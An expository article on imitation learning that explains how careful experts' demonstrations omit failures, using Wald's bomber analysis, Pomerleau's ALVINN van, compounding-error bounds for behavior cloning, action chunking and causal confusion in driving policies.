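# Survivorship bias in demonstrations from careful experts, and what imitators fail to learn

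## What a careful expert's record contains and what it leaves out

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from examples of someone performing it. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions and receives numerical rewards for them. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) distinguishes the two by whether the human expert grades the system's behavior or demonstrates the task. Engineers often use demonstrations when trial and error would wreck equipment or hurt somebody.

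Experts are also careful in those settings, so their records contain few examples of what can go wrong. A good driver's log has almost no skids, but a system that learns to drive from that log will still have to drive on roads where cars skid.

A policy is a rule, now usually a neural network, that maps an agent's observations to its actions. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of an expert's observations and actions. Behavior cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the expert's observation.

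### What behavior cloning minimizes

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, give a standard formulation. Write $x_t$ for the state at time $t$, $u_t$ for the action, $\pi^*$ for the expert's policy and $\pi_\theta$ for a learner with adjustable parameters $\theta$. A common measure of disagreement in a single state is the squared distance between the two actions. Over a trajectory $\xi$ of $T$ steps the total is

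$$J(\theta \mid \xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \pi_\theta(x_t) - \pi^*(x_t) \rVert^2$$

and behavior cloning looks for the parameters that make this total small on average over the expert's trajectories:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; E_{\xi \sim p(\xi \mid \pi^*)} \, J(\theta \mid \xi)$$

The trouble sits in the subscript. Every policy produces its own distribution of trajectories,

$$p(\xi \mid \pi) = p(x_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(u_t \mid x_t)\, p(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, u_t)$$

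where $p(x_0)$ describes how trips start and the last factor is the physics of the world. Each action helps to determine the next state, so a different policy meets different states. What a user cares about is disagreement on the trajectories that the learner itself produces. Laskey and colleagues split that quantity in two:

$$E_{p(\xi \mid \pi_{\hat\theta})} J = \underbrace{E_{p(\xi \mid \pi_{\hat\theta})} J - E_{p(\xi \mid \pi^*)} J}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{E_{p(\xi \mid \pi^*)} J}_{\text{loss}}$$

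Behavior cloning addresses only the second term. The first comes from covariate shift, the difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner meets when it acts. Small errors can compound as they carry the learner further from the expert's states.

A state that the expert never enters contributes nothing to the training loss. Two policies that agree everywhere the expert went have the same loss, even if one would brake at a cliff edge the expert never reached and the other would accelerate.

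### Wald's bombers

Survivorship bias is the mistake of treating the cases that came through some selection as if they were all the cases. (The similar-sounding "survival bias" of adversarial imitation learning, where the learner's reward comes from a second network that learns to tell its behavior from the expert's, is a different fault: as Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues (2020), in *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain, a reward that never falls below zero can favor prolonging the episode over finishing the task.)

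The usual illustration is the story of Abraham Wald, a mathematician who studied aircraft damage for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. In the popular version, officers want to add armor where returning bombers have the most holes, and Wald tells them to armor the engines instead. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, compared the story with the documents and found very little evidence for its most dramatic scenes. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice about armor. The core of the story does have a source in W. Allen Wallis, a colleague, who later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald reasoned from the assumption that hits were spread evenly over the aircraft.

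The memoranda reached print decades after the war, and one of their hypothetical examples shows the method well. Wald (1980), in *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, supposes that 400 planes set out and 359 come back. Of these, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four, which makes 202 hits in all. Assume that enemy fire brought down all 41 missing planes, and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability $q$, however many it has already taken. A plane with $i$ hits then gets home with probability $q^i$, so every returning plane with $i$ hits stands for $1/q^i$ planes that took that many. Scaled up in this way, the damaged survivors must account for all 160 planes that did not come home untouched:

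$$\frac{68}{q} + \frac{29}{q^2} + \frac{12}{q^3} + \frac{10}{q^4} = 160$$

The solution is about 0.85. The 68 planes with one hit, for instance, stand for 80.

The same correction works for each part of the plane. The engines make up 26.9% of the surface, so an even spread would put about 54 of the 202 hits there, but the surviving planes have only 39. The chance of surviving a hit on a given part is 0.85 times that part's share of the observed hits, divided by its share of the surface.

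| Part | Share of surface | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance of surviving one hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 0.61 |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 0.95 |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 0.85 |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 0.98 |

Two of the inputs did not come from holes in returning planes. One is the number of planes that set out. The other is where bullets land before any plane goes down, which Wald proposed to get from the dispersion of the guns or by firing dummy bullets. He stated that this second input is indispensable. Suppose the plane has two areas and all the holes on the survivors are in the first. That damage fits equally well whether the enemy never hits the second area or every hit there is fatal.

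### Failures that someone filtered out and failures that never happened

Most of the accidents missing from a careful expert's record never happened, whereas the bombers missing from Wald's data were real planes that had been shot down and counted. If a navigator routes around every gun battery, the plane returns from each mission undamaged, and there are no lost planes for a statistician to account for. The log would be the same whether the plane's engines were armored or fragile.

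A data set can lack failures for two reasons. A filtered failure happened but is missing from the record, for example because the crash destroyed the recorder, a company deleted trips with collisions before releasing the data, or a laboratory kept only the successful robot runs. A prevented failure never happened, because the expert acted in time. Filtering and prevention both produce violation-free data, meaning demonstrations that contain no accident or broken safety rule, and the data alone don't show which process produced them.

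The difference matters because reweighting, the standard statistical repair, can correct for filtered records but not for prevented failures. Reweighting counts each surviving record $1/s$ times, where $s$ is the probability that a record of its kind passed the filter. If a company kept one in ten of its trips with hard braking, each kept trip counts ten times. Wald's $1/q^i$ is a weight of this form. The method requires an estimate of $s$, and $s$ must be above zero. If a filter removes every crash, there are none left to reweight, although a count of the deleted files would at least show how many there were. When failures are prevented, the archive may contain every trip and still have no crashes to reweight.

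In practice, the distinction between what the record contains and what it leaves out is less clear, because even careful experts sometimes make mistakes. The important property is then coverage, the range of states and actions that appear in the data with non-negligible frequency. If one trip in 10,000 includes a slide on ice, reweighting can give that trip more influence in training. But the policy's behavior on ice would then depend on one driver's reaction on one afternoon, which is only slightly better than having no example.

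It can also be hard to tell from outside which kind of gap a data set has. In *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of training data for robots, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) list failure and recovery trajectories among the signals that are still scarce. They also merged data from six families of robot datasets into one collection of 10,207 hours, and their quality checks marked 135 of those hours for exclusion because of problems such as sudden jumps in the motion and extreme values. The checks are meant to catch bad recordings, though a sudden jump could also be a real slip or collision. But removing 1.3% of the hours cannot explain much of the scarcity. The rest could be runs that the original teams threw away, or failures that skilled operators never let happen. Asking those teams for their old files could recover discarded runs, but learning about failures that never happened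 requires new data or knowledge from somewhere else.

### A road beside a drop

In an invented example, a road runs along a mountainside with a drop on the right. A white line follows the edge, a meter and a half inside it. An engineer has logs of 1,000 trips, each with camera images and steering angles. The drivers all keep their right wheels about half a meter to the left of the line, so about two meters from the drop, and no one comes within a meter of the edge on any trip.

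Most obviously, the record omits states the expert never visited. The logs contain no image taken half a meter from the edge, and therefore no example of how to steer there. Cars may still get that close. If trips are independent, zero close passes in 1,000 trips is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 3 in 1,000. On a road that carries 10,000 cars a day, that could mean up to about 30 close passes daily.

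The logs also do not show what happens when a car goes over the drop, because no car did. Nothing in the data distinguishes the drop from a strip of grass. A few close passes would not supply this information, because the drivers would presumably have steered back in time, and the log would show the correction but not the fall it prevented.

The recorded steering angles also leave out why the car stays where it does, which every driver on that road knows. The rules "stay two meters away from the drop" and "follow the white line at half a meter" produce the same steering on all 1,000 trips, so their training losses are equal and would remain equal after a million more trips on the same road. The rules differ where a road crew has resurfaced a stretch and not yet repainted the line. There, the first rule still keeps the car on the road, but a policy that learned the second has no line to follow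 and might instead follow a tar seam that wanders toward the edge. Nothing in the data favors the first rule, and a bright painted line is probably easier to extract from pixels than the distance to the drop.

Some of these gaps are much riskier to close than others. A handful of ordinary trips along an unmarked stretch, still two meters from the drop, would safely distinguish between the two rules. Finding out how a car handles on loose gravel half a meter from the edge would be dangerous.

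### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau encountered these problems in practice at Carnegie Mellon University between 1989 and 1991. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van using a low-resolution camera image. The first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road scenes and drove the van along a 400-meter path through a wood at half a meter per second. In *ALVINN*, the 1989 paper on that version, Pomerleau was already considering training the network on a live human driver. He warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need examples of returning to the center of the road after a mistake.

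Two years later, Pomerleau described the live training in use in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A person drives the van while the network trains on the current camera image as input and the person's current steering direction as the desired output. This method is now called behavior cloning. Pomerleau writes that because the person keeps to the center of the road, "the network will never be presented with situations where it must recover". The papers from 1989 to 1991 present this as a difficulty he foresaw (the phrase there is "potential problems"), and they report no run without the remedy. Later authors have made this a little more dramatic. Laskey and colleagues, for example, write that Pomerleau observed the car steering toward the edge of the road and failing to recover.

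To supply the missing views, software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimeters, moving nearby pixels more than distant ones to keep the perspective right. It also adjusted the driver's steering direction for each of the 14 new images to allow for the displacement. Pomerleau's 1990 companion paper, *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, adds small rotations and explains that the corrected steering direction is the one that brings the van back to the point the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead. About five minutes of driving at 4 miles per hour was enough to train the network. It could then drive the van at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road that were not in the training run.

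The shifted images cover states the driver never visited, without sending the van into them. This works because Pomerleau could supply two things the driver's log lacked, which were how a flat road looks from a quarter of a meter to the left and how a driver should steer there. A geometric formula supplied the recovery steering, since no human had demonstrated it. The shifted images add no information about outcomes or reasons. On the mountain road, a network trained on them would learn the same return to the center whether the car had strayed toward the rock face or toward the drop.

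The 1990 paper also contains a real counterpart to the white line. Pomerleau trained a network on a dirt road that was hard to make out, although a clearly visible ditch ran along the right. The trained network drove well in that direction, but on the way back, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. Pomerleau examined its hidden units and found that they detected the road itself only weakly and relied heavily on the position of the ditch. Researchers now use the term causal confusion for a policy's reliance on something that accompanies the expert's action in the data but does not cause it. Shifting the images does not help, because the ditch moves with the road in every copy. Pomerleau advised exposing networks to a wider variety of situations during training, and in this case one more pass in the opposite direction might well have been enough, with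 no risk to anybody.

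## How small errors carry a cloned policy into states the expert never visited

Pomerleau shifted his camera images because he expected a cloned driver's small steering errors to add up. Twenty years later, Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that if a policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the expert's states, its extra cost over a trip of $T$ steps is at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

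### The quadratic bound

Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, say 1 when the car is off course and 0 otherwise, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a trip under policy $\pi$. Assume the expert is deterministic, and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert in the states the expert reaches at step $t$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the trip.

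Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still among the expert's states. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$. From then on the training data offer no guidance, and the bound allows for the worst, a cost of 1 on each of the $T-t+1$ steps that are left:

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon$$

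A learner can do this badly. If all its mistakes fall on the first step, it goes wrong there with probability $T\varepsilon$, and if it never recovers, it is off course for all $T$ steps. Mistakes spread evenly over the trip lead to roughly half as many expected steps off course, or fewer. The table gives the expected number of steps off course for a learner that errs at a constant rate, first if it never recovers from a mistake and then if it recovers one step later.

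| Steps $T$ | Error rate $\varepsilon$ | Bound $T^2\varepsilon$ | No way back | Immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 0.001 | 40 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

The 37 is the sum of $1 - 0.99^t$ over the 100 steps. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the total error when the policy cannot recover, but only doubles it when recovery is immediate.

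*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) cites an example by Kääriäinen that lies in between. A model predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, and at test time it has to use its own last prediction. The sequence has two possible values, and one mistake flips everything that follows until a second mistake flips it back. With the numbers in the first row, the formula for this case gives about 29 wrong items out of 100.

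### Recoverability

Recoverability is how little a single wrong action costs if the expert takes over immediately afterward. Ross and colleagues write $u$ for an upper limit on that cost. Let $Q^{\pi^*}_k(s,a)$ be the expected cost, over $k$ steps, of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and leaving the rest to the expert. Then $u$ satisfies

$$Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s,a) - Q^{\pi^*}_{T-t+1}(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u$$

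for every action and every state that the learner can reach at step $t$. Now imagine that the learner drives the first part of a trip and the expert the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action, which matters only if the two disagree, and then adds at most $u$. After $T$ such moves the learner is driving the whole trip, so

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\tilde\varepsilon$$

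where $\tilde\varepsilon$ is the rate of disagreement in the states that the learner itself visits.

On the mountain road, a car that strays half a meter toward the rock face before the expert takes over again loses perhaps a second or two of good driving. A wrong turn of the wheel at the very edge loses the rest of the trip, which makes $u$ as large as $T$ and the bound quadratic again. A single cliff is enough to do this, because $u$ has to cover the worst state the learner can reach. Ross and Bagnell also use driving near a cliff edge as an example in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014), where they object that most imitation methods use only which action was correct and ignore how much worse the wrong ones would be.

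A small $u$ does not rescue behavior cloning by itself, because cloning keeps $\varepsilon$ low and the bound contains $\tilde\varepsilon$. An expert could bring a car back from anywhere in a wide, flat field. A policy that has only ever seen the middle of a road may leave the road and keep going. The "immediate recovery" column assumes both that the world permits a return and that the learner knows how to make one, and a careful expert's log contains few examples of returning. (DAgger, the algorithm that Ross and colleagues propose, lowers $\tilde\varepsilon$ directly by asking the expert to label the states the learner has reached.)

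### Counting trips instead of steps

The quadratic bound became a standard argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the bound greatly overstates the amount of data that cloning needs, at least under certain assumptions.

The simplest version of their argument needs only a few lines. Suppose that the expert and all the candidate policies are deterministic, that the expert's own policy is among the candidates, and that training picks a candidate which matches every recorded action on $n$ trips. Let $p$ be a candidate's probability of departing from the expert at least once during a trip. It matches all $n$ trips with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. With $|\Pi|$ candidates, the chance that any candidate at least this bad gets through is at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. So with confidence $1-\delta$ the chosen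 policy has

$$p \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With a million candidates and 95% confidence, about 1,700 trips are enough to bring $p$ down to 1%, regardless of how long each trip is. The older analysis used the same data to bound the error rate per step and then multiplied by the trip length $T$, so it would require about 170,000 trips if each had 100 steps.

The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound still holds for a given $\varepsilon$, but a set of whole trips is stronger evidence than an average error rate. A policy that makes exactly one mistake on every 100-step trip has an $\varepsilon$ of only 1%, yet the first recorded trip would rule it out.

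Picking a policy that matches every action is fragile, since a slightly imperfect fit brings the factor $T$ back. The main result of Foster and colleagues therefore uses the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a policy by $\log(1/\pi(a \mid x))$ for each expert action $a$ in state $x$. This loss is already common in practice, and language models train on it. If the total reward of a trip lies between 0 and $R$, the policy's expected shortfall is at most

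$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

When the only reward is 1 for arriving, $R$ is 1 and the shortfall doesn't depend on the trip's length. When each step can earn up to 1, $R$ equals $T$, and the shortfall grows linearly with $T$ instead of quadratically.

Several assumptions carry this result:

- The policy class contains the expert's policy.
- The expert is deterministic. With a randomizing expert and rewards at every step, the number of trips needed can go back to growing as $T^2$.
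- The policy is stationary, meaning that the same rule applies at every step, or at least the steps share parameters. If each step has a separate rule to learn, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$.

Under these assumptions, querying the expert during learning does not help in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, in which a wrong action loses at most 1 if the expert takes over. Every method, with or without queries, has a shortfall proportional to $T/n$ on this problem. Queries can help when the problem has more structure. In one of their examples, the expert's action in a certain state would immediately reveal which of two policies it follows, but the expert never visits that state. A learner that deliberately goes there and queries the expert needs only a handful of episodes. Cloning cannot use that state, and neither can DAgger,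 which does not deliberately seek it out.

Foster and colleagues' experiments fit the theory. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking figure and for an Atari game, with rewards scaled so that the expert always earned about 1. As the horizon grew, the imitator's shortfall hardly changed for the walker and shrank slightly for the game. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) had also found that plain cloning did very well in benchmark tests, and called for new benchmarks that capture the problems seen in robotics. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, however, the expert was a neural network with the same architecture as the imitator, so the policy class was certain to contain the expert.

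The policy class may not contain a human expert, who remembers what happened a moment ago and notices things the camera misses. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) analyzes this case and shows that cloning with the logarithmic loss multiplies the error of the best available policy by a factor that grows with the horizon.

The guarantee is also limited for safety because it relies on making departures from the expert rare and assumes the worst outcome after each one. If that outcome is a car falling into a ravine, 1% of trips is far too many. Reducing $p$ to one in a million would take about 17 million demonstrated trips by the formula above.

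### Continuous actions

A steering angle is a real number, and no learner predicts real numbers exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate this with a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. From $n$ noise-free samples, a learner can estimate the function to within about $1/n$, but in the worst case its predictions are exactly right with probability zero. A cloned driver with the same limitation will differ from the expert on the first step of every trip, even if only by a hundredth of a degree. How far it strays from the expert's path depends on whether these errors shrink or grow.

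Their main theorem concerns systems in which one would expect them to shrink. The systems are exponentially stable, which means that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, and this holds both when nobody steers and when the expert does. The learner does not know the dynamics and has only the demonstrations. Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's own states with $n$ demonstrations. For any method that returns a "simple" policy, some system in the family makes the error in operation at least a constant times

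$$1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_n$$

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. A policy is simple here if it has no memory, its average action changes smoothly with the state, and any randomness it adds is the same everywhere. It makes no difference how the method uses the demonstrations. The theorem even covers offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed log and may know the costs.

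This is consistent with the guarantee from Foster and colleagues, which depends on the learner matching the expert exactly over whole episodes. A learner can do this when the actions are discrete, such as chess moves or words, and an episode without a departure has no error to compound. With continuous actions, every episode has departures, so $p$ is 1 and the guarantee gives no useful bound. Rounding the steering angle to the nearest degree would make the actions discrete, but Simchowitz and colleagues point out that the rounding error can compound exponentially.

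Their theorem describes the worst case. The walking figure also has continuous actions, yet its imitators did no worse over 500 steps than over 50. So exponential growth in error is possible in a stable system, but not usual.

### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The proof rests on a pair of systems that the expert's data cannot tell apart. Each has a state with two coordinates, $p$ and $q$, and two controls, $u$ and $v$ (the letters $p$ and $u$ now have new meanings). Setting one parameter of the construction to 0.4 gives round numbers, with a prime for the value at the next step:

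$$\text{System A:}\quad p' = 1.4p + 0.6q + u, \qquad q' = -0.6p + 0.2q + v$$

$$\text{System B:}\quad p' = -0.9p + 0.6q + u, \qquad q' = 0.2q + v$$

Left alone, both systems settle down to zero. Each has its own expert:

$$\text{Expert A:}\quad u = -1.4p - 0.6q, \qquad v = 0.6p$$

$$\text{Expert B:}\quad u = 0.9p - 0.6q, \qquad v = 0$$

Either expert, in the right system, removes any deviation in $p$ in a single step.

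Every demonstration starts with $p = 0$. Both experts then choose $u = -0.6q$ and $v = 0$, $p$ stays at zero, and $q$ shrinks by a factor of five at each step. The two experts' logs are identical, however many the learner collects.

A learner that fits these logs will also choose $u = -0.6q$ when $p$ is zero. For other values of $p$ it has to add some response of its own, $u = ap - 0.6q$, and nothing in the data determines $a$. The deviation then evolves as

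$$p' = (1.4 + a)\,p \;\;\text{in A}, \qquad p' = (-0.9 + a)\,p \;\;\text{in B}$$

The deviation shrinks in system A only if $a$ is between −2.4 and −0.4, and in system B only if $a$ is between −0.1 and 1.9, so no value of $a$ shrinks it in both. With the best compromise, $a = -0.25$, the deviation grows by 15% per step in either system, going from a millimeter to about a meter in 50 steps.

Part of the damage comes from copying the expert correctly. In system A, a deviation in $p$ pushes $q$ the other way, and the $0.6q$ term then pulls $p$ back. The learner's $-0.6q$ cancels that term. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would be a poor imitation of the expert in the demonstrated states. In the full proof, the first small deviation comes from another region of the state space, where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate.

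A single demonstration with $p$ away from zero would be enough to tell which system it is. The expert's logs contain none, just as the mountain drivers' logs contain no close passes.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a harsher result for systems that may be unstable when nobody steers. The error can grow as $2^T$, up to a ceiling, for every method that uses expert data alone, whatever kind of policy it returns. At $T = 20$, that is a factor of about a million. This is also a worst case, and it requires a state with enough dimensions, though the number required grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

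### Action chunking

In the stable case, more complicated policies can avoid compounding errors. For example, consider the one-dimensional system $x' = \pm\rho x + u$, where $\rho$ is greater than 1 and the learner does not know the sign. A smooth policy without memory fails for at least one of the signs. A policy that applies $-\rho x$ on odd steps and $+\rho x$ on even steps brings the state to zero within two steps, because one of the two must be the right correction. A policy with memory could also infer the sign from how the state responds to its first action.

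Robotics engineers depart from simplicity in a different way, called action chunking. The policy predicts the next $k$ actions from one observation and executes some or all of them before using a new observation. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a hard stable system of the kind their theorem describes. With plain cloning, error in operation rose during training even as error on held-out demonstrations fell. Purely random actions did better than the learned policies because the system damped them. The learned policies that executed chunks of four or eight actions avoided the exponential growth in error.

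Their explanation is that a policy in the middle of a chunk does not react to its own deviations, so the system's natural stability has time to remove them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves a matching guarantee that fairly short chunks are enough to keep the error from growing with the horizon in a system that is stable when left alone.

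In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) compared chunked policies with "delayed" ones, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. On Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks, policies that act on the current observation succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunked policies 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%. Making fewer decisions therefore does not explain chunking's success on these tasks. An older observation helps because the learner has had less time to drift when it is taken. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, the rates were 28.0%, 75.2% and 51.6%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute chunking's advantage over delay there to an averaging effect, since a chunked policy learns to predict each action from many different delays.

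They also found a clear example of human behavior that a memoryless policy cannot represent. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators reach the handle, pause for several steps and then pull. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a policy whose only input is the current observation has no information about how long the pause has lasted. This violates the first assumption listed above.

Chunking has an obvious safety drawback, which is that the policy cannot respond to a new hazard until the current chunk ends. For example, a car whose steering is fixed for the next second will not swerve if a dog runs into the road during that second.

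 Chunk length is therefore a compromise between damping the policy's own errors and reacting to the world.

### Spread

The distribution of the expert's states can also limit how errors compound. Simchowitz and colleagues call a distribution well spread if the logarithm of its probability density changes at a rate of at most $L$ within some convex region, and the state rarely falls outside that region or close to its edge. If the expert's states are well spread at every step after the first, plain behavior cloning is enough, and its error in operation exceeds its training error by a factor that grows only linearly with $T$ (plus a small term for the edge of the region). The result also requires that both policies be smooth and deterministic, that the training error be below about $1/L$, and that the expert stabilize the system, which may be unstable without control.

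The demonstrations from systems A and B fail this test because their $p$ is always zero, so the states lie on a line and have no density in the plane.

A normal distribution illustrates the condition for data that vary a little. If the expert's position is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the logarithm of its density changes at a rate of $3/\sigma$ at three standard deviations from the center. If the region is everything within that distance, $L$ is $3/\sigma$ and the training error must stay below $\sigma/3$. When the expert varies a tenth as much, this limit is also a tenth as large.

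One can infer from this, although Simchowitz and colleagues do not say so, that a careful expert who stays near a safe operating point supplies data with the least spread. The more steadily the expert operates, the less information the data contain about how the system responds to deviations, which the learner will make. This inference is limited because spread is sufficient for cloning to work, but nobody has shown that it is always necessary.

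Skill at correcting deviations cannot remove all the spread in the states an expert visits. Suppose wind pushes a car sideways at each step by a random amount with standard deviation $w$. A driver who corrects a tenth of the offset per step ends up with a spread of about $2.3w$ in the car's position, and one who corrects all of it still has a spread of $w$. A driver who stays at home on windy days can reduce the spread much further. An expert's avoidance of disturbances therefore probably harms the data more than quick reactions to them do.

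Adding random noise to the expert's actions is one way to restore the spread of states in the demonstrations. On the mountain road, drivers would have to steer slightly off course at random, which is reasonable two meters from the drop but much less reasonable at half a meter.

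## How a policy comes to copy the signs of a decision instead of its causes

Adding noise to demonstrations exposes a learner to more states, but a cloned policy can also fail in states the expert encountered regularly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings of the driver's view, which includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. For one network, the dashboard is covered. Both reach a low training error, but the network trained with the dashboard visible drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake when the light is on.

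### Seeing a light and setting it

A made-up example shows how the training error can stay low. Suppose a driver brakes when, and only when, a pedestrian is crossing ahead. Every 200 video frames include one crossing, which lasts 20 frames. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame.

| Pedestrian ahead | Brake light | Driver | Frames in every 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
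| Yes | On | Brakes | 19 |
| Yes | Off | Brakes | 1 |
| No | Off | Does not brake | 179 |
| No | On | Does not brake | 1 |

The rule "brake when the light is on" agrees with the driver in 198 of the 200 frames. It is wrong only when a pedestrian has just appeared or just left, the two moments when the driver makes a decision. A car that starts with the light off and follows this rule never brakes.

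In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Here the previous frame has arrows to everything in the current one. The pedestrian is there because they were there a moment ago, and the light is on because the driver was braking. Within the current frame, only the pedestrian has an arrow to the driver's action. The light is still correlated with the action because both depend on what happened just before.

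In the log, the light is on in 20 of every 200 frames and the driver brakes in 19 of those 20, so the probability of braking given that the light is on is 95%. This is $p(A \mid X)$, where $A$ is the action and $X$ is something observed. Suppose an experimenter rewires the bulb and switches it on at random. The driver ignores it and still brakes 10% of the time. This is $p(A \mid do(X))$, the probability of the action when somebody sets $X$ from outside and so cuts the arrows leading into it. Once the learner is driving, its own actions control the light, so the 95% no longer applies.

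De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner that matches the expert under every such intervention must have the right causal graph. Finding the graph from the log alone is difficult. In one of their test tasks, the expert's previous action shared 0.65 bits of information with the current action, while the two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71. A standard method for finding causes checks whether an input is still informative once the past is known. None of these three inputs was, because the past almost completely determined the present, so the method would have found no causes for the expert's action.

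### Tests with the previous action added

To test whether such confusion occurs in practice, de Haan and colleagues used five standard tasks: MountainCar (in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill), a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and three Atari games. They gave some policies the previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a number printed in a corner of the screen. The other policies had the same architecture and demonstrations but not this input. The policies given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never reached it. In Pong, they scored lower than the other policies when they played, even though they predicted the expert's moves in held-out games more accurately.

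These inputs were added deliberately. De Haan and colleagues also reprint a result from a more natural case, in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019). Wang, Devin and colleagues trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on 2.5 million frames from the game's own navigation system. Each policy saw the front camera image and a computed view from above, which in some versions also included the car's recent path or a road map.

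| Orientation of the view from above | Added to it | Perplexity | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel | Nothing | 0.989 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Direction of travel | Recent path | 0.834 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Direction of travel | Map | 1.010 | 2.99 | 4.12 |
| North up | Nothing | 0.969 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North up | Recent path | 0.853 | 2.56 | 6.60 |
| North up | Map | 0.975 | 1.92 | 3.46 |

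Perplexity here is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action on held-out data, so lower is better. When it fell from 0.989 to 0.834, that probability rose from about 37% to about 43% in a typical frame, but the number of collisions nearly doubled. Results varied widely between runs (±2.55 without the path and ±5.72 with it), but the pattern is the same in both orientations.

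Wang and colleagues attribute this to cloning's tendency to overfit the expert's data, and de Haan and colleagues to causal confusion. Nobody tested which inputs the policies relied on. Adding the map also made driving worse, but it didn't improve prediction, so extra inputs can apparently do harm in more than one way. The problem occurred even though the training data included recoveries. Wang and colleagues disturbed the expert's steering every 30 seconds and kept the frames in which the expert got back on course.

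### Searching for the right inputs

The repair that de Haan and colleagues propose has two stages. In the first, one network learns to imitate the expert from every possible subset of the inputs. A mask $G$ contains a one for each input that the policy may see and a zero for each input that it may not. The network receives the masked inputs together with the mask,

$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G])$$

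where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\phi$ stands for the network's parameters. Each training example comes with a random mask. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ masks, and so $2^n$ policies inside one network. In the brake-light example there are four, which see both the pedestrian and the light, one of them, or neither.

The second stage picks a mask, and there are two ways of doing it. One uses trial runs:

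1. Draw a mask at random, with all masks equally likely at the start.
2. Let the policy with that mask complete an episode, and record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression of reward on the entries of the masks tried so far. The weight on each entry estimates how much seeing that input helps.
4. Draw the next mask with probability proportional to $e^{\langle w, G\rangle}$, where $w$ contains the weights, and repeat. At the end, keep the most probable mask.

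Hopper's 14 inputs allow 16,384 masks, but the regression keeps the search manageable because it estimates only one weight per input and a constant.

The other way is to query the expert. The learner collects states by running a mixture of all the policies, finds the states where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. It then prefers masks whose policies agree with the answers. In the brake light example, the policies disagree most when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off, and one answer from the expert is enough to show which input matters.

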